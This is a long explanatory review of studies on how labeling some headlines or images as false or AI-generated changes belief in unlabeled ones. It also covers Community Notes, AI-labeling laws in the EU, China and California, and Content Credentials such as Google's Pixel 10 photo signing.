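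The two experiments differ more in the direct effect. Clayton and colleagues' "Disputed" tag lowered belief by 0.24, compared with about 0.10 in Pennycook's experiment. If the spillover were always a third of the direct effect, it would have been around 0.08 for Clayton's tag. The estimate was well below that, at 0.02, although the interval doesn't exclude 0.08. Taken at face value, their estimates imply a break-even share of only 8% for "Disputed" and 11% for "Rated false". At the upper end of the spillover interval for "Disputed", the share would be 31%, close to Pennycook's figures.

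One possible explanation for the missing spillover, besides chance, is that participants were on their guard. Clayton and colleagues had them rate several true and false political statements before the headlines, and suggest that this may have made the tags more effective. It may also have made participants judge each untagged headline on its merits, regardless of the labels on the others. Weak tags can't explain the missing spillover, because these tags were more effective than the ones that produced a spillover. More noticeable tags should produce a larger spillover, as they did in Pennycook's second experiment.

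In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) also found no spillover. In March 2021 they showed nine Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Under four of the six false posts, some participants saw a short comment from another user saying that the post was wrong, with or without a link to a fact-check. Belief in the two uncorrected false posts rose by 0.04 when the comments had no links and fell by 0.06 when they did, but neither change was statistically significant.

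This is a weak test of the implied truth effect. The comments themselves lowered belief by 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and an effect a third that size would have been hard to detect. A missing comment is also a weaker sign than a missing tag that a post is true, because readers don't expect other users to check every post and object to the false ones.

There is much more evidence on the headlines that carry warnings. Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. A high proportion of the false posts in these experiments had labels, so the results are a poor guide to a platform where very few do.

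### General warnings and belief in true news

Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning modeled on a message that Facebook had shown its users. Before the participants began, the researchers told some of them that social media contains misleading articles and gave them advice on spotting these. Among people who saw no tags, the warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and belief in true ones by 0.12. The difference could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the warning helped people tell true headlines from false ones.

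Tagging some headlines as "Disputed" can also act as a general warning, because seeing several tags in a feed reminds readers that false stories are around. If this makes readers more suspicious of every headline, it counteracts their inference that untagged headlines have been checked. A near-zero spillover onto untagged headlines could therefore be two opposing effects canceling out. No experiment described here separates them.

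The "Rated false" tags seem to have reversed the drop in belief in true headlines that the general warning caused. Among people who had read the warning, the tags raised belief in true headlines by about 0.17 points, several times the spillover in Pennycook's first experiment. People who saw both the warning and the tags believed true headlines about 0.05 points more than people who saw neither. Perhaps readers who expect false stories are reassured when tags seem to show which ones they are. But this rests on one statistically significant interaction among several that Clayton and colleagues tested, and the same pattern for the "Disputed" tags was weaker and not significant.

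Other research on general warnings is mixed. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes an experiment in which they did not change how truthful people found false stories. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation all lowered belief in false information, but also made factual information seem less credible. The second effect matters because people already tend to doubt too much. Wack and Warren also cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles, which found that people are worse at recognizing true news than false news.

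### Crowd-written notes on X

X now runs a large system that displays only warnings. Volunteers in its Community Notes program write notes about posts and rate each other's notes, and X shows the ones that raters find helpful under the post. Volunteers can also write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X never displays those, so the system lacks the remedy that worked in Pennycook's second experiment.

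Few false posts on X display a note. Wack and Warren collected posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify, and looked up their notes in data released that October. Of the 29,294 posts, 3.3% displayed a note. Contributors had written notes on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false, and X displayed a note on 27.5% of these, or about 7% of all the posts Grok judged false. Some of Grok's verdicts may be wrong, since another AI model agreed with about 80% of a sample of its "false" verdicts. The share of all false posts on X that display a note may well be lower, since somebody had already been suspicious of the posts in this study.

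The break-even share of 26% to 32% comes from experiments with much higher coverage than the 7% of false posts that get a note on X. If it applied to X, the notes would raise average belief in false posts. But a reader who gives a post a 50% chance of being true, and knows that 7% of false posts get a note, should raise that estimate by only 1.8 points when there is no note, compared with 17 points for the missing tag in Pennycook's first experiment. If the actual spillover shrank in the same proportion, the break-even share would be about 4%, and the notes would do slightly more good than harm. That depends on whether X users realize how few posts get a note, which none of these studies measured.

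Notes also arrive late. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the research organization ISD, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. Most views come in the first few hours, so many people see the post before its note appears. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) compared professional fact-checks with the spread of election misinformation and found similar problems. However, notes tend to go to popular posts. The 3.3% of questioned posts that displayed a note had 5.3% of the likes.

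Field studies of the notes mostly measure what happens to posts that get one. The charity Full Fact (2025) cites early surveys by Twitter (now X) in which people who read a note were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw the post without it. Researchers at the University of Rochester studied 264,600 posts and compared those whose notes scored just high enough to appear with those whose notes just missed. Users were 32% more likely to delete their post when its note was public. The break-even calculation also leaves out these deletions, which stop posts from misleading more people.

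Neither comparison can detect a spillover, because neither has a control group that sees no notes. A positive spillover would make the notes look more effective than they are. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites a finding that posts labeled misleading get 37% fewer retweets than posts judged not misleading. That comparison also lacks a control group without notes, and it compares different kinds of posts. The review concludes that there isn't enough data to say how well community notes work against misinformation.

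X could measure the spillover by hiding all notes from a random group of users for a few weeks and comparing how readily they and other users share posts that never had a note. To measure belief as well, it would have to survey both groups. Outside researchers can't run this experiment without a platform's help. Pennycook and colleagues wrote that Facebook had been reluctant to share its data and had made it extremely difficult for academics to run studies there. Such limits are partly why the best evidence on warnings still comes from online surveys in which people rate headlines.

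## Labels on AI-generated images and belief in unlabeled ones

Labeling some images "AI-generated" can make people slightly more confident that unlabeled ones are real. In a German experiment, the increase was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A much larger study also found an increase, while another team found a total effect close to zero. Some readers seem to take "AI-generated" to mean "false" and a missing label to mean "true", which makes false stories with real photographs more believable.

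### Reassurance and suspicion

Suppose someone scrolls past 12 news pictures, and three have an "AI-generated" label. The person may trust the other nine more, because the platform seems to label AI images and hasn't labeled these. The person may also become suspicious of them, because a feed with three AI images could easily contain more that the platform missed.

Both reactions are reasonable, and which should be stronger depends on what the person believed beforehand. Suppose someone sees 12 pictures, three of them labeled, and thinks the platform catches half of all AI images and never labels a real photograph. They should estimate that about six pictures are AI-made, three of them unlabeled, so six of the nine unlabeled pictures, or 67%, are real. If they had assumed that half the pictures were AI-made, they should now trust an unlabeled one more. If they had assumed that only one in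 ten was, they should trust it less, because their estimate that it is real drops from 90% toward 67%. The earlier formulas for warnings can't produce this drop because they hold the reader's prior belief fixed.

The inference also depends on what share of AI images the person thinks the platform labels. If they think it labels three quarters, the same three labels imply that 89% of the unlabeled pictures are real. If they think it labels a third, the figure is 33%. This share is hard to guess accurately. In a 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, YouTube labeled about half of the uploaded AI content, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%.

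Some evidence suggests that people have both reactions. In the focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, one participant liked AI labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". But in the survey that followed, 67% of the people who had seen a label on every AI image said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none. The question may have suggested the idea to them, but the result shows how readily people assume that labeling is incomplete.

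### The German experiment

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an April 2025 experiment in which 877 German Instagram users saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six showed real news photographs. The other six showed AI-made or altered images that had circulated on social media, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. Everyone else saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three randomly chosen AI images. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

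Both labels lowered ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09. Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031). This rise is about a fifth of the direct effect, compared with a third in the experiments on headlines by Pennycook and colleagues, but it is larger than the 0.011 rise they found for belief. The labels' wording made no detectable difference, but this is a weak test because the small print under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media.

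The rise would be welcome if it were limited to real photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a significant increase of 0.024 for unlabeled real photographs and a nonsignificant increase of 0.011 for unlabeled AI images. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, and the researchers say their sample was too small to determine whether the effects differ. The labels may have increased belief in both kinds of image equally.

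Six of the nine unlabeled pictures were real, so someone who knew the labeling policy and the mix of pictures should have raised their estimate from 50% to 67%. The participants knew neither, and a rise of 0.019 could mean that most of them ignored the missing labels, or that reassurance and suspicion nearly canceled out.

The break-even calculation for warnings on headlines also works here. If a label lowers belief in an AI image by 0.091 and raises belief in each unlabeled AI image by 0.011, labeling lowers average belief in AI images once coverage exceeds about 11%. The threshold is 17% with the overall spillover of 0.019, and 25% with the top of that estimate's confidence interval. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms had labeled 33% of the deepfakes and 61% of the test uploads. Both rates are above all three thresholds, so on these figures AI labels do more good than harm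 to people's beliefs about AI images. The earlier doubts apply here too, since Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the spillover only at 50% coverage. Their participants were also young, with an average age of 31 and only four aged 65 or older, and older participants tended to believe the pictures more.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger survey experiments, in which a total of 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI-generated images were labeled, people rated the unlabeled content as more authentic. Because this very large study also found an increase, the German result is unlikely to be a fluke.

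### Labels in a mixed set

The direct effect in Germany was about twice as large as in an earlier American experiment. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant one post with a misleading AI image. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for the German ratings. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary between people and images. Because each participant saw only one post, the experiment couldn't measure a spillover.

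The German participants may have reacted more strongly because they saw labeled and unlabeled pictures side by side. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, described as written by either a person or an AI. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect.

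If the same is true of images, an "AI-generated" label will reduce trust in a picture more in a feed where some pictures have no label than in a gallery where every picture has one. That would lower L, the belief in labeled items. It wouldn't show whether people believe the unlabeled pictures more, because a labeled picture can look worse by comparison without any change in belief in the others. The two image experiments also differ in country, date and the question they asked, so mixing labeled and unlabeled pictures is only one possible explanation for the gap between their results.

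### When reassurance and suspicion cancel out

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, tested whether labeling some political images changed how people judged unlabeled ones. They showed people labeled images, then measured how strongly people believed that a human had made unlabeled AI images. The total effect was near zero. The researchers argue that the labels implied that later unlabeled images were authentic but also made people more skeptical, and that these two effects offset each other.

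Researchers usually separate such pathways with a mediation analysis, which in its simplest form needs two estimates: how much the labels raise skepticism, and how much belief in an image decreases with skepticism among people who saw the same labels. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that runs through skepticism. Researchers attribute the rest of the total effect to everything else, which here would include reassurance.

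As an invented example, suppose labels raise skepticism by half a point, and each additional point of skepticism goes with a 4-point drop in belief. The effect through skepticism is then −2 points. If the total effect of labels on belief is zero, their effect through everything else must be +2 points.

A total of zero will therefore always appear to consist of two offsetting effects, unless the estimate for skepticism is also zero. This makes the evidence for reassurance only as good as the evidence for the skepticism pathway. Researchers can randomly assign who sees labels, but not who becomes skeptical. People who are good at spotting AI images may be more skeptical in general and would doubt those particular images anyway. The analysis would then attribute too much of the doubt to skepticism and overstate reassurance by the same amount.

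An experiment could separate the two more convincingly by making people suspicious without using labels. One group would read that some of the pictures are AI-made and see no labels. The other would read the same notice and see labels on some of the pictures. Both groups would know that some pictures were AI-made, so if the second group believed the unlabeled pictures more, the difference would come mostly from reassurance.

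Other evidence suggests that a single label does little to make people more suspicious in general. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a survey experiment with 3,861 British adults, an AI label made a policy article seem less accurate but did not make readers more worried about misinformation in online news. A feed with several labels might have a larger effect.

Labeling some content as AI-generated doesn't always make people trust unlabeled content more. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) labeled news headlines as AI-generated and found no spillover onto unlabeled ones, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. People may draw fewer conclusions from an unlabeled headline than from an unlabeled photograph because a photograph seems to show that something happened.

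### Reading an origin label as a verdict on truth

The survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* tested all four combinations of true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images, so its results can show whether a label helps people judge claims or just makes them reject anything labeled. Researchers who test only false claims with AI images can't distinguish these two effects.

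In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union each saw 24 simulated social media posts, six for each combination of human-made or AI-generated image and true or false claim. One post used a human-made image to support the false claim that a previously unknown species had been seen in Chernobyl. Another used an AI-generated image to illustrate the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about each claim.

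A control group saw no labels but read that some posts might contain AI images. This is close to the design suggested above, because even people who saw no labels had a reason to be suspicious. In the second group, every AI image had an "AI-Generated" label. In the last group, one third of the AI images had no label, and one third of the human-made images were mislabeled as AI-generated.

The table compares the control group with the two label groups combined. The changes are approximate and come from the study's regression coefficients, for a typical participant and post.

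| Image | Claim | Change in belief when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | −3 percentage points |
| AI-generated | True | −5 points |
| Human-made | False | +3 points |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as lawmakers hope. But they raised belief in false claims with human-made images by about as much, and reduced belief in true claims with AI images even more. Overall, participants became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity, a standard measure of discernment on which zero means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), whereas the three changes in belief above were much clearer.

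None of these changes in belief was warranted. Half of the claims with AI images were true, as were half of those with human-made images, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true. Warnings on headlines should raise trust in unlabeled headlines to some extent, but these labels should not have changed belief in claims with unlabeled images. The extra three points of belief in false claims were therefore all excess trust.

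Outside the experiment, a label may be some evidence about whether a claim is true. If people mostly use realistic AI images to illustrate hoaxes, a reader is right to doubt a claim that comes with one. A label also matters when the picture is the only evidence. Once people know that the picture of Mike Tyson waving a Palestinian flag in the ring is artificial, they have little reason to believe he did it. Knowing that a photograph is real is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a real photograph can have a false caption.

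Labeling AI images more completely won't solve this problem. The second group saw perfect labeling, and its accuracy on posts with human-made images did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw labeling mistakes. A platform that labeled every AI image correctly would still leave all real photographs unlabeled, including those with false captions. The break-even calculation for the German experiment left these out. Someone spreading a hoax could also avoid the label by using an old photograph instead of an AI image.

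The three-point increase may underestimate the spillover, because about a sixth of the human-made images in the two label groups were mistakenly labeled, which probably made people believe those posts less. The researchers also conclude that labeling some images makes people more likely to believe false claims with unlabeled AI images, but their evidence for this is weaker. Participants judged false claims with AI images less accurately in the group where some of those images lacked labels. This would happen even without a spillover, because fewer of the images carried a warning.

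The researchers suggest two explanations for the result on human-made images. People may have assumed that the platform labels false claims and concluded that unlabeled posts were true. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI images and away from older tricks, such as taking a photograph out of context. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers had told the label groups that the platform labels images that might be AI-generated, so a correct description of the system did not prevent the effect. But they had also asked participants to look for false claims, which may have led people to treat any label as a hint more than they would while scrolling through a real feed.

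### How far people equate "AI-generated" with "false"

Other studies have also found that AI labels can lower belief in true claims. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels on AI images made people less likely to believe and share political posts, even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi found the same for headlines, whether a person or an AI had written them. An "AI-generated" label had about a third of the effect of a "false" label, and the researchers attribute the AI label's effect to participants assuming that AI had written the whole story without human supervision.

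Some experiments found no such confusion. Sanderson and colleagues found that labels changed people's beliefs about how an image was made but not about whether its content was true. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested written arguments, which moved readers' views on policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. Of the people told that an AI or a human expert had written the arguments, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion or to judgments of accuracy.

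The type of content may explain part of this disagreement. A reader can assess an argument for a policy without knowing who wrote it, but a news photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera was there. That can't be the whole explanation, since Sanderson and colleagues also used images. The news site The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which AI labels made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. If that result holds up, platforms can't assume that an AI label always lowers belief in the content it marks.

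Wittenberg and colleagues compared different label wordings. The label "Manipulated" lowered belief in misleading posts by 0.27 standard deviations, nearly twice as much as "AI-generated". In a second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. These stronger labels suit a platform that wants to mark only misleading images. But they would give readers more reason to assume that unlabeled posts had been checked for truth, and none of the image experiments has measured their effect on belief in unlabeled posts. The German "Misleading" label comes closest, but its effect on unlabeled posts was part of the combined estimate.

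### Labeling rules in the EU, China and California

Lawmakers are making AI labels more common, but none of the three main sets of rules will put a visible label on every AI image.

Since August 2, 2026, the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act have required companies whose AI systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable to give companies until December 2, 2026 to add the marks to output from systems already on the market, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

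The duty to show people a visible label is narrower. It falls on whoever uses the AI system professionally, and it covers deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, notes that the rule exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. An unlabeled picture in a European feed may therefore be a real photograph, a deepfake from a private individual, an AI image that isn't realistic enough to count as a deepfake, or an image that legally should have been labeled.

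Platforms have a looser obligation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that labeling isn't a direct legal duty, although official guidance treats it as a clear expectation. Sekwenz counted about 153 million moderation decisions on synthetic media that platforms had reported to an EU database up to April 2026. About 130 million were removals and 1.4 million were labels. Because the count covers only reported decisions, it doesn't show how many labels users see.

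In June 2026, the European Commission also published a voluntary code to help companies comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). A March draft proposed separate icons for content that is entirely "AI GENERATED" and for existing content that is "AI MODIFIED". The German experiment included a real photograph of Greta Thunberg in which somebody had altered the words on a protest sign. The distinction would help in such cases, because calling the picture "AI-generated" would suggest that the whole scene was invented.

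China's rules are broader and have applied since September 1, 2025. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues' summary, they cover text, audio, video and images, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and penalize people who remove labels or put them on human-made content. Article 6 of the official Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content also requires platforms to check uploads and show how certain they are. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform must label it as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform labels the file as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the file as "suspected".

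On a platform that follows these rules, a missing label means the metadata, the uploader and the platform's own detection all gave no sign of AI. That is stronger evidence that a picture is real than a missing label in Europe, where the duty to label images visibly has more exceptions. But a "suspected" label shows readers that the platform is sometimes unsure, which could make them more suspicious of everything else. None of the experiments above tested graded labels.

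California's governor signed the state's AI Transparency Act in September 2024, and a 2025 amendment moved its start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The Act requires large AI providers to embed hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate. Providers must also offer users a visible label, which users can decline. Starting January 1, 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to tell users when a file contains reliable data about its origin, and prohibits them from knowingly removing that data.

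## Verification marks and the items that lack them

If some pictures in a feed come with proof that a camera took them, a careful reader should trust the others a little less. Two economists went much further in 1981, concluding that when proof costs nothing, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who doesn't offer it. In a laboratory test, many people were less suspicious than that. Researchers have mainly studied images that have a mark, so it is still mostly unknown whether readers distrust news images that lack one.

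### Why buyers should assume the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may print the number on the box or leave it blank, but may not lie. Grossman argues that buyers should assume that a box with no number is empty.

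To see why in a smaller example, suppose a box holds one to five apples, each number is equally likely, and buyers pay $1 for each apple they expect to find.

If every box were blank, buyers would expect three apples and pay $3. A seller with four or five apples would then earn more by printing the number. Once those sellers do so, a blank box must hold one, two or three apples. The average is two, so the price of a blank box falls to $2, and sellers with three apples now earn more by printing the number too. The remaining blank boxes hold one or two apples and sell for $1.50, so sellers with two apples also print the number. In the end only the boxes with one apple stay blank, and they sell for $1.

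Vague labels don't help the seller either. If a box is labeled "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Grossman found it remarkable that the argument works even for a monopolist, who has no honest competitors. If the argument holds, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. For pictures, this would mean that nobody needs to label AI images, because the owners of real photographs would prove them real and readers would assume that everything else is fake.

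Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, came to the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide test data but can't falsify them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is then to reveal everything. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Suppose a heat pump has ten test scores, and its box has room for only three and shows 8, 9 and 9. The buyer should conclude that the other seven are 8 or lower, but they needn't be terrible, since there was no room to show them.

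Both arguments depend on strong assumptions. Proof has to be free and easy to check, as it is for a diamond's weight but not for a doctor's skill. (Grossman shows that when quality is hard to check, a guarantee against breakdown can replace proof, and buyers should then be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full guarantee.) Buyers must also know that the seller is holding something back. Milgrom points out that buyers in the model can in effect verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know".

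The conclusion weakens considerably if some sellers have no way to prove anything. Suppose half of the sellers in the apple example can't prove their number, whatever it is. Out of 100 boxes, 50 are then blank for that reason, and they average three apples. Among the 50 sellers who could provide proof, the 20 with one or two apples keep quiet. The 70 blank boxes hold 180 apples in total, so each sells for $2.57. The price depends on how many sellers can provide proof:

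| Sellers who can prove their number | Price of a blank box |
|---|---|
| None | $3.00 |
| 10% | $2.94 |
| 50% | $2.57 |
| 90% | $1.71 |
| All | $1.00 |

Sellers with few apples can now pass as sellers who lack proof. This hurts a seller who has five apples but can't prove it, and the harm grows as more of the other sellers get proof. Photographers whose cameras can't sign their pictures are in the same position.

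### Too little suspicion in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. According to the theory, senders should end up disclosing nearly everything.

Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Their stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those beliefs. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough when senders withheld information. The receivers' actions were also closely related to their stated beliefs, so they seem to have misinterpreted the silence rather than failed to act on their beliefs.

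In the apple example, such buyers might pay $2.50 for a blank box. That modest misjudgment would be enough to make hiding bad news worthwhile for sellers with one or two apples, and buyers would overpay by $1 on average.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of skepticism when receivers had no repeated feedback. Receivers who regularly find out what a silent sender was hiding can learn from it. People who scroll past news pictures seldom find out which ones were fake, so they are more like the receivers without feedback.

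Receivers who are not skeptical enough of a silent sender can still trust that sender less than one who had no way to disclose anything, so too little skepticism is compatible with a negative spillover effect. Silence in the game comes from someone who knows the answer, but a picture in a news feed may lack a mark because the camera was old. A reader who ignores the missing mark could be repeating the receivers' mistake, or could be right that it means very little.

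### What Content Credentials do to trust in news images

The best-known marks for pictures are Content Credentials, signed records of how a file was made. A camera or editing program adds an entry to the file that describes what it did, such as taking the photo or combining it with another. It then adds a cryptographic signature, a code that stops matching if somebody alters the signed data. An app or website can check the signature and show the record to viewers. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of companies that includes Google, develops the standard.

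Content Credentials are origin labels, but they can work like verification marks if readers trust a picture more when it has a good origin record and less when it has none.

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, had 595 people in the United States and Britain rate nine images and videos in a mock Twitter feed. They rated the same posts again in a feed where each one had an icon that opened its provenance record. For about half of the participants, all the records were complete and valid. For the others, some records were "incomplete", which happens when somebody edits a file with software that doesn't support the provenance standard, or "invalid", which happens when somebody tampers with the record.

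On a five-point scale, trust in honest media fell by 0.53 points when the record was incomplete and by 1.14 when it was invalid. The figure for incomplete records comes from a single news article, so it may not apply to other content. Rating the article twice does not fully explain that drop, because trust fell by 0.48 points more between the two rounds among people who saw an incomplete record than among people who saw a normal one.

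An invalid record is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but harmless editing in an ordinary program can leave a record incomplete. Feng and colleagues think that participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. One participant suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". Yet participants rated their own understanding of the icons and records at 4.11 out of 5 on average. The records did help with deceptive pictures made by combining several images, lowering trust in them by 0.65 to 0.75 points, depending on the topic.

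Every post in the second feed had an icon, so the experiment didn't measure trust in unmarked pictures beside marked ones. Reactions to incomplete records are a poor guide to reactions to missing ones. With an incomplete record, the reader sees a notice that something is wrong, while an unmarked picture looks normal, so the reaction to a missing record is probably weaker.

The experiment did detect a related spillover, using a suitable comparison group. Posts with normal records gained 0.08 points more trust when some of the other posts had incomplete or invalid records than when every record was normal. That is 2% of the scale's length, about the same as the rise for unlabeled images in the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues. This result suggests that flawed records on some posts reassure people about the rest, much as warnings do.

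The largest study of Content Credentials had more encouraging results for publishers. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed previews of news articles to 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway. Under the image, each preview had either no label, only a logo, a short note on the image's source, or a full panel with details of checks and edits. Compared with no label, the logo raised trust in the news outlet by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, the short note by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. In the United States, the logo made no difference.

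These gains may partly reflect a loss of trust in the outlets without labels. Each participant rated two outlets in turn, and most saw a different level of labeling on each. Many people who rated an outlet without labels therefore also saw labels on the other outlet's articles, sometimes beforehand. If those labels made them doubt the unlabeled images, the difference in trust between labeled and unlabeled outlets would overstate how much labels raise trust.

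Trattner and colleagues did not report a separate test comparing trust in an unlabeled outlet between people who had already seen labels and people who hadn't. They have shared their data, so somebody could run one. The study also used only real photographs, so it can't show whether labels help people tell real images from fake ones. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the labels than trusted ones did. Any outlet with properly documented photos could benefit this way, whatever the quality of its reporting.

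Forstner, Lysova and colleagues came closer to measuring the spillover in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*. They had 202 people read news articles and repeatedly choose the next one from four recommendations. In three of the groups, two of the four recommendations had a label on the picture, either a simple C2PA label or a letter grade "A" for the quality of the image's record. A fourth group saw no labels. This design is nearly right for testing partial labeling, but participants rated only the article they chose.

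Labels made no statistically significant difference to average trust in the chosen article's image, which was 4.81 out of 7 without labels and between 4.93 and 5.20 with them. Trust in the article itself rose significantly, even though the labels described only the image. When asked what the label meant, 44% of those who saw one said it showed how trustworthy the article was. Only 2% to 6% of people opened the explanation, which could have corrected this misreading.

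Forstner and colleagues measured article trust by asking people how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this article most among all 4 recommended articles". The result is hard to interpret because a higher score could mean that people trusted their chosen article more or that they trusted the other three less. If they tended to say this about labeled articles, part of the rise might come from distrust of the unlabeled ones. Separate ratings for all four articles would show which explanation is right.

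Account verification badges, such as the check marks next to names on social media, may also change trust in accounts that lack them. In the mock feed by Feng and colleagues, only the news outlets had verified accounts. All participants saw these accounts in both rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether a missing badge lowers trust. Disclosure theory suggests that the effect should depend on who can get a badge. If a platform gives badges only to well-known people, readers can infer little about an ordinary user's honesty from a missing one. If it sells them, a missing badge may show only that the user didn't want to pay. A badge also applies to the account, so even a reader who trusts the badge has to judge each post separately.

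### Google's reason for marking every Pixel 10 photo

In September 2025, Google published *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) to explain why its Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to every JPEG photo from the built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna write that if only synthetic content has an "AI" label, users falsely believe that unlabeled content is not AI, which they call "the implied truth effect". Google instead divides media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it.

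The proof is hard to forge because the phone creates a signing key inside its security chip, and Google certifies the key only after checking that the phone and the camera app are genuine. Each key signs just one photo, so nobody can use the keys to link two pictures to the same person. Without this protection, a witness who needs to stay anonymous might prefer to have no proof. But a signature can't show that the scene was real, because someone could use a Pixel 10 to photograph an AI-generated image on a screen.

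Some of the extra trust in unlabeled images is warranted, as it is for headlines without warnings, so Google's account of the problem is too simple. Suppose a feed has 80 real photographs and 20 AI images, and the platform labels 12 of the AI images, or 60%, which is close to the rate Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their test uploads. Of the 88 unlabeled pictures, 80 are real and eight are AI-made, so a careful reader's confidence that an unlabeled picture is real should rise from 80% to 91%.

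To cancel out this rise, Google would need credentials on far more photographs than its own phones take. Suppose 10% of the real photographs in the feed carry Content Credentials that viewers can see. That leaves 72 real photographs and eight AI images unmarked, so an unmarked picture has a 90% chance of being real instead of 91%. To bring the chance back down to 80%, 60% of the real photographs would need credentials, the same share as the AI images that are marked. The stamps in Pennycook's second headline experiment met this condition, since "TRUE" and "FALSE" covered equal shares of the true and false headlines. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that Content Credentials need widespread adoption to reach their full potential.

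Google's plan also makes files without proof suspect. These include AI images from tools that don't add credentials, but also photographs from older phones and pictures whose credentials a platform removed after upload. Someone who photographs a flood with a five-year-old phone may have no proof to offer. Grossman's argument doesn't justify assuming the worst about that person, who isn't withholding proof and would have to buy a new device to get it. If readers do so anyway, the plan will have replaced excessive trust in AI images with unwarranted distrust of authentic photographs.

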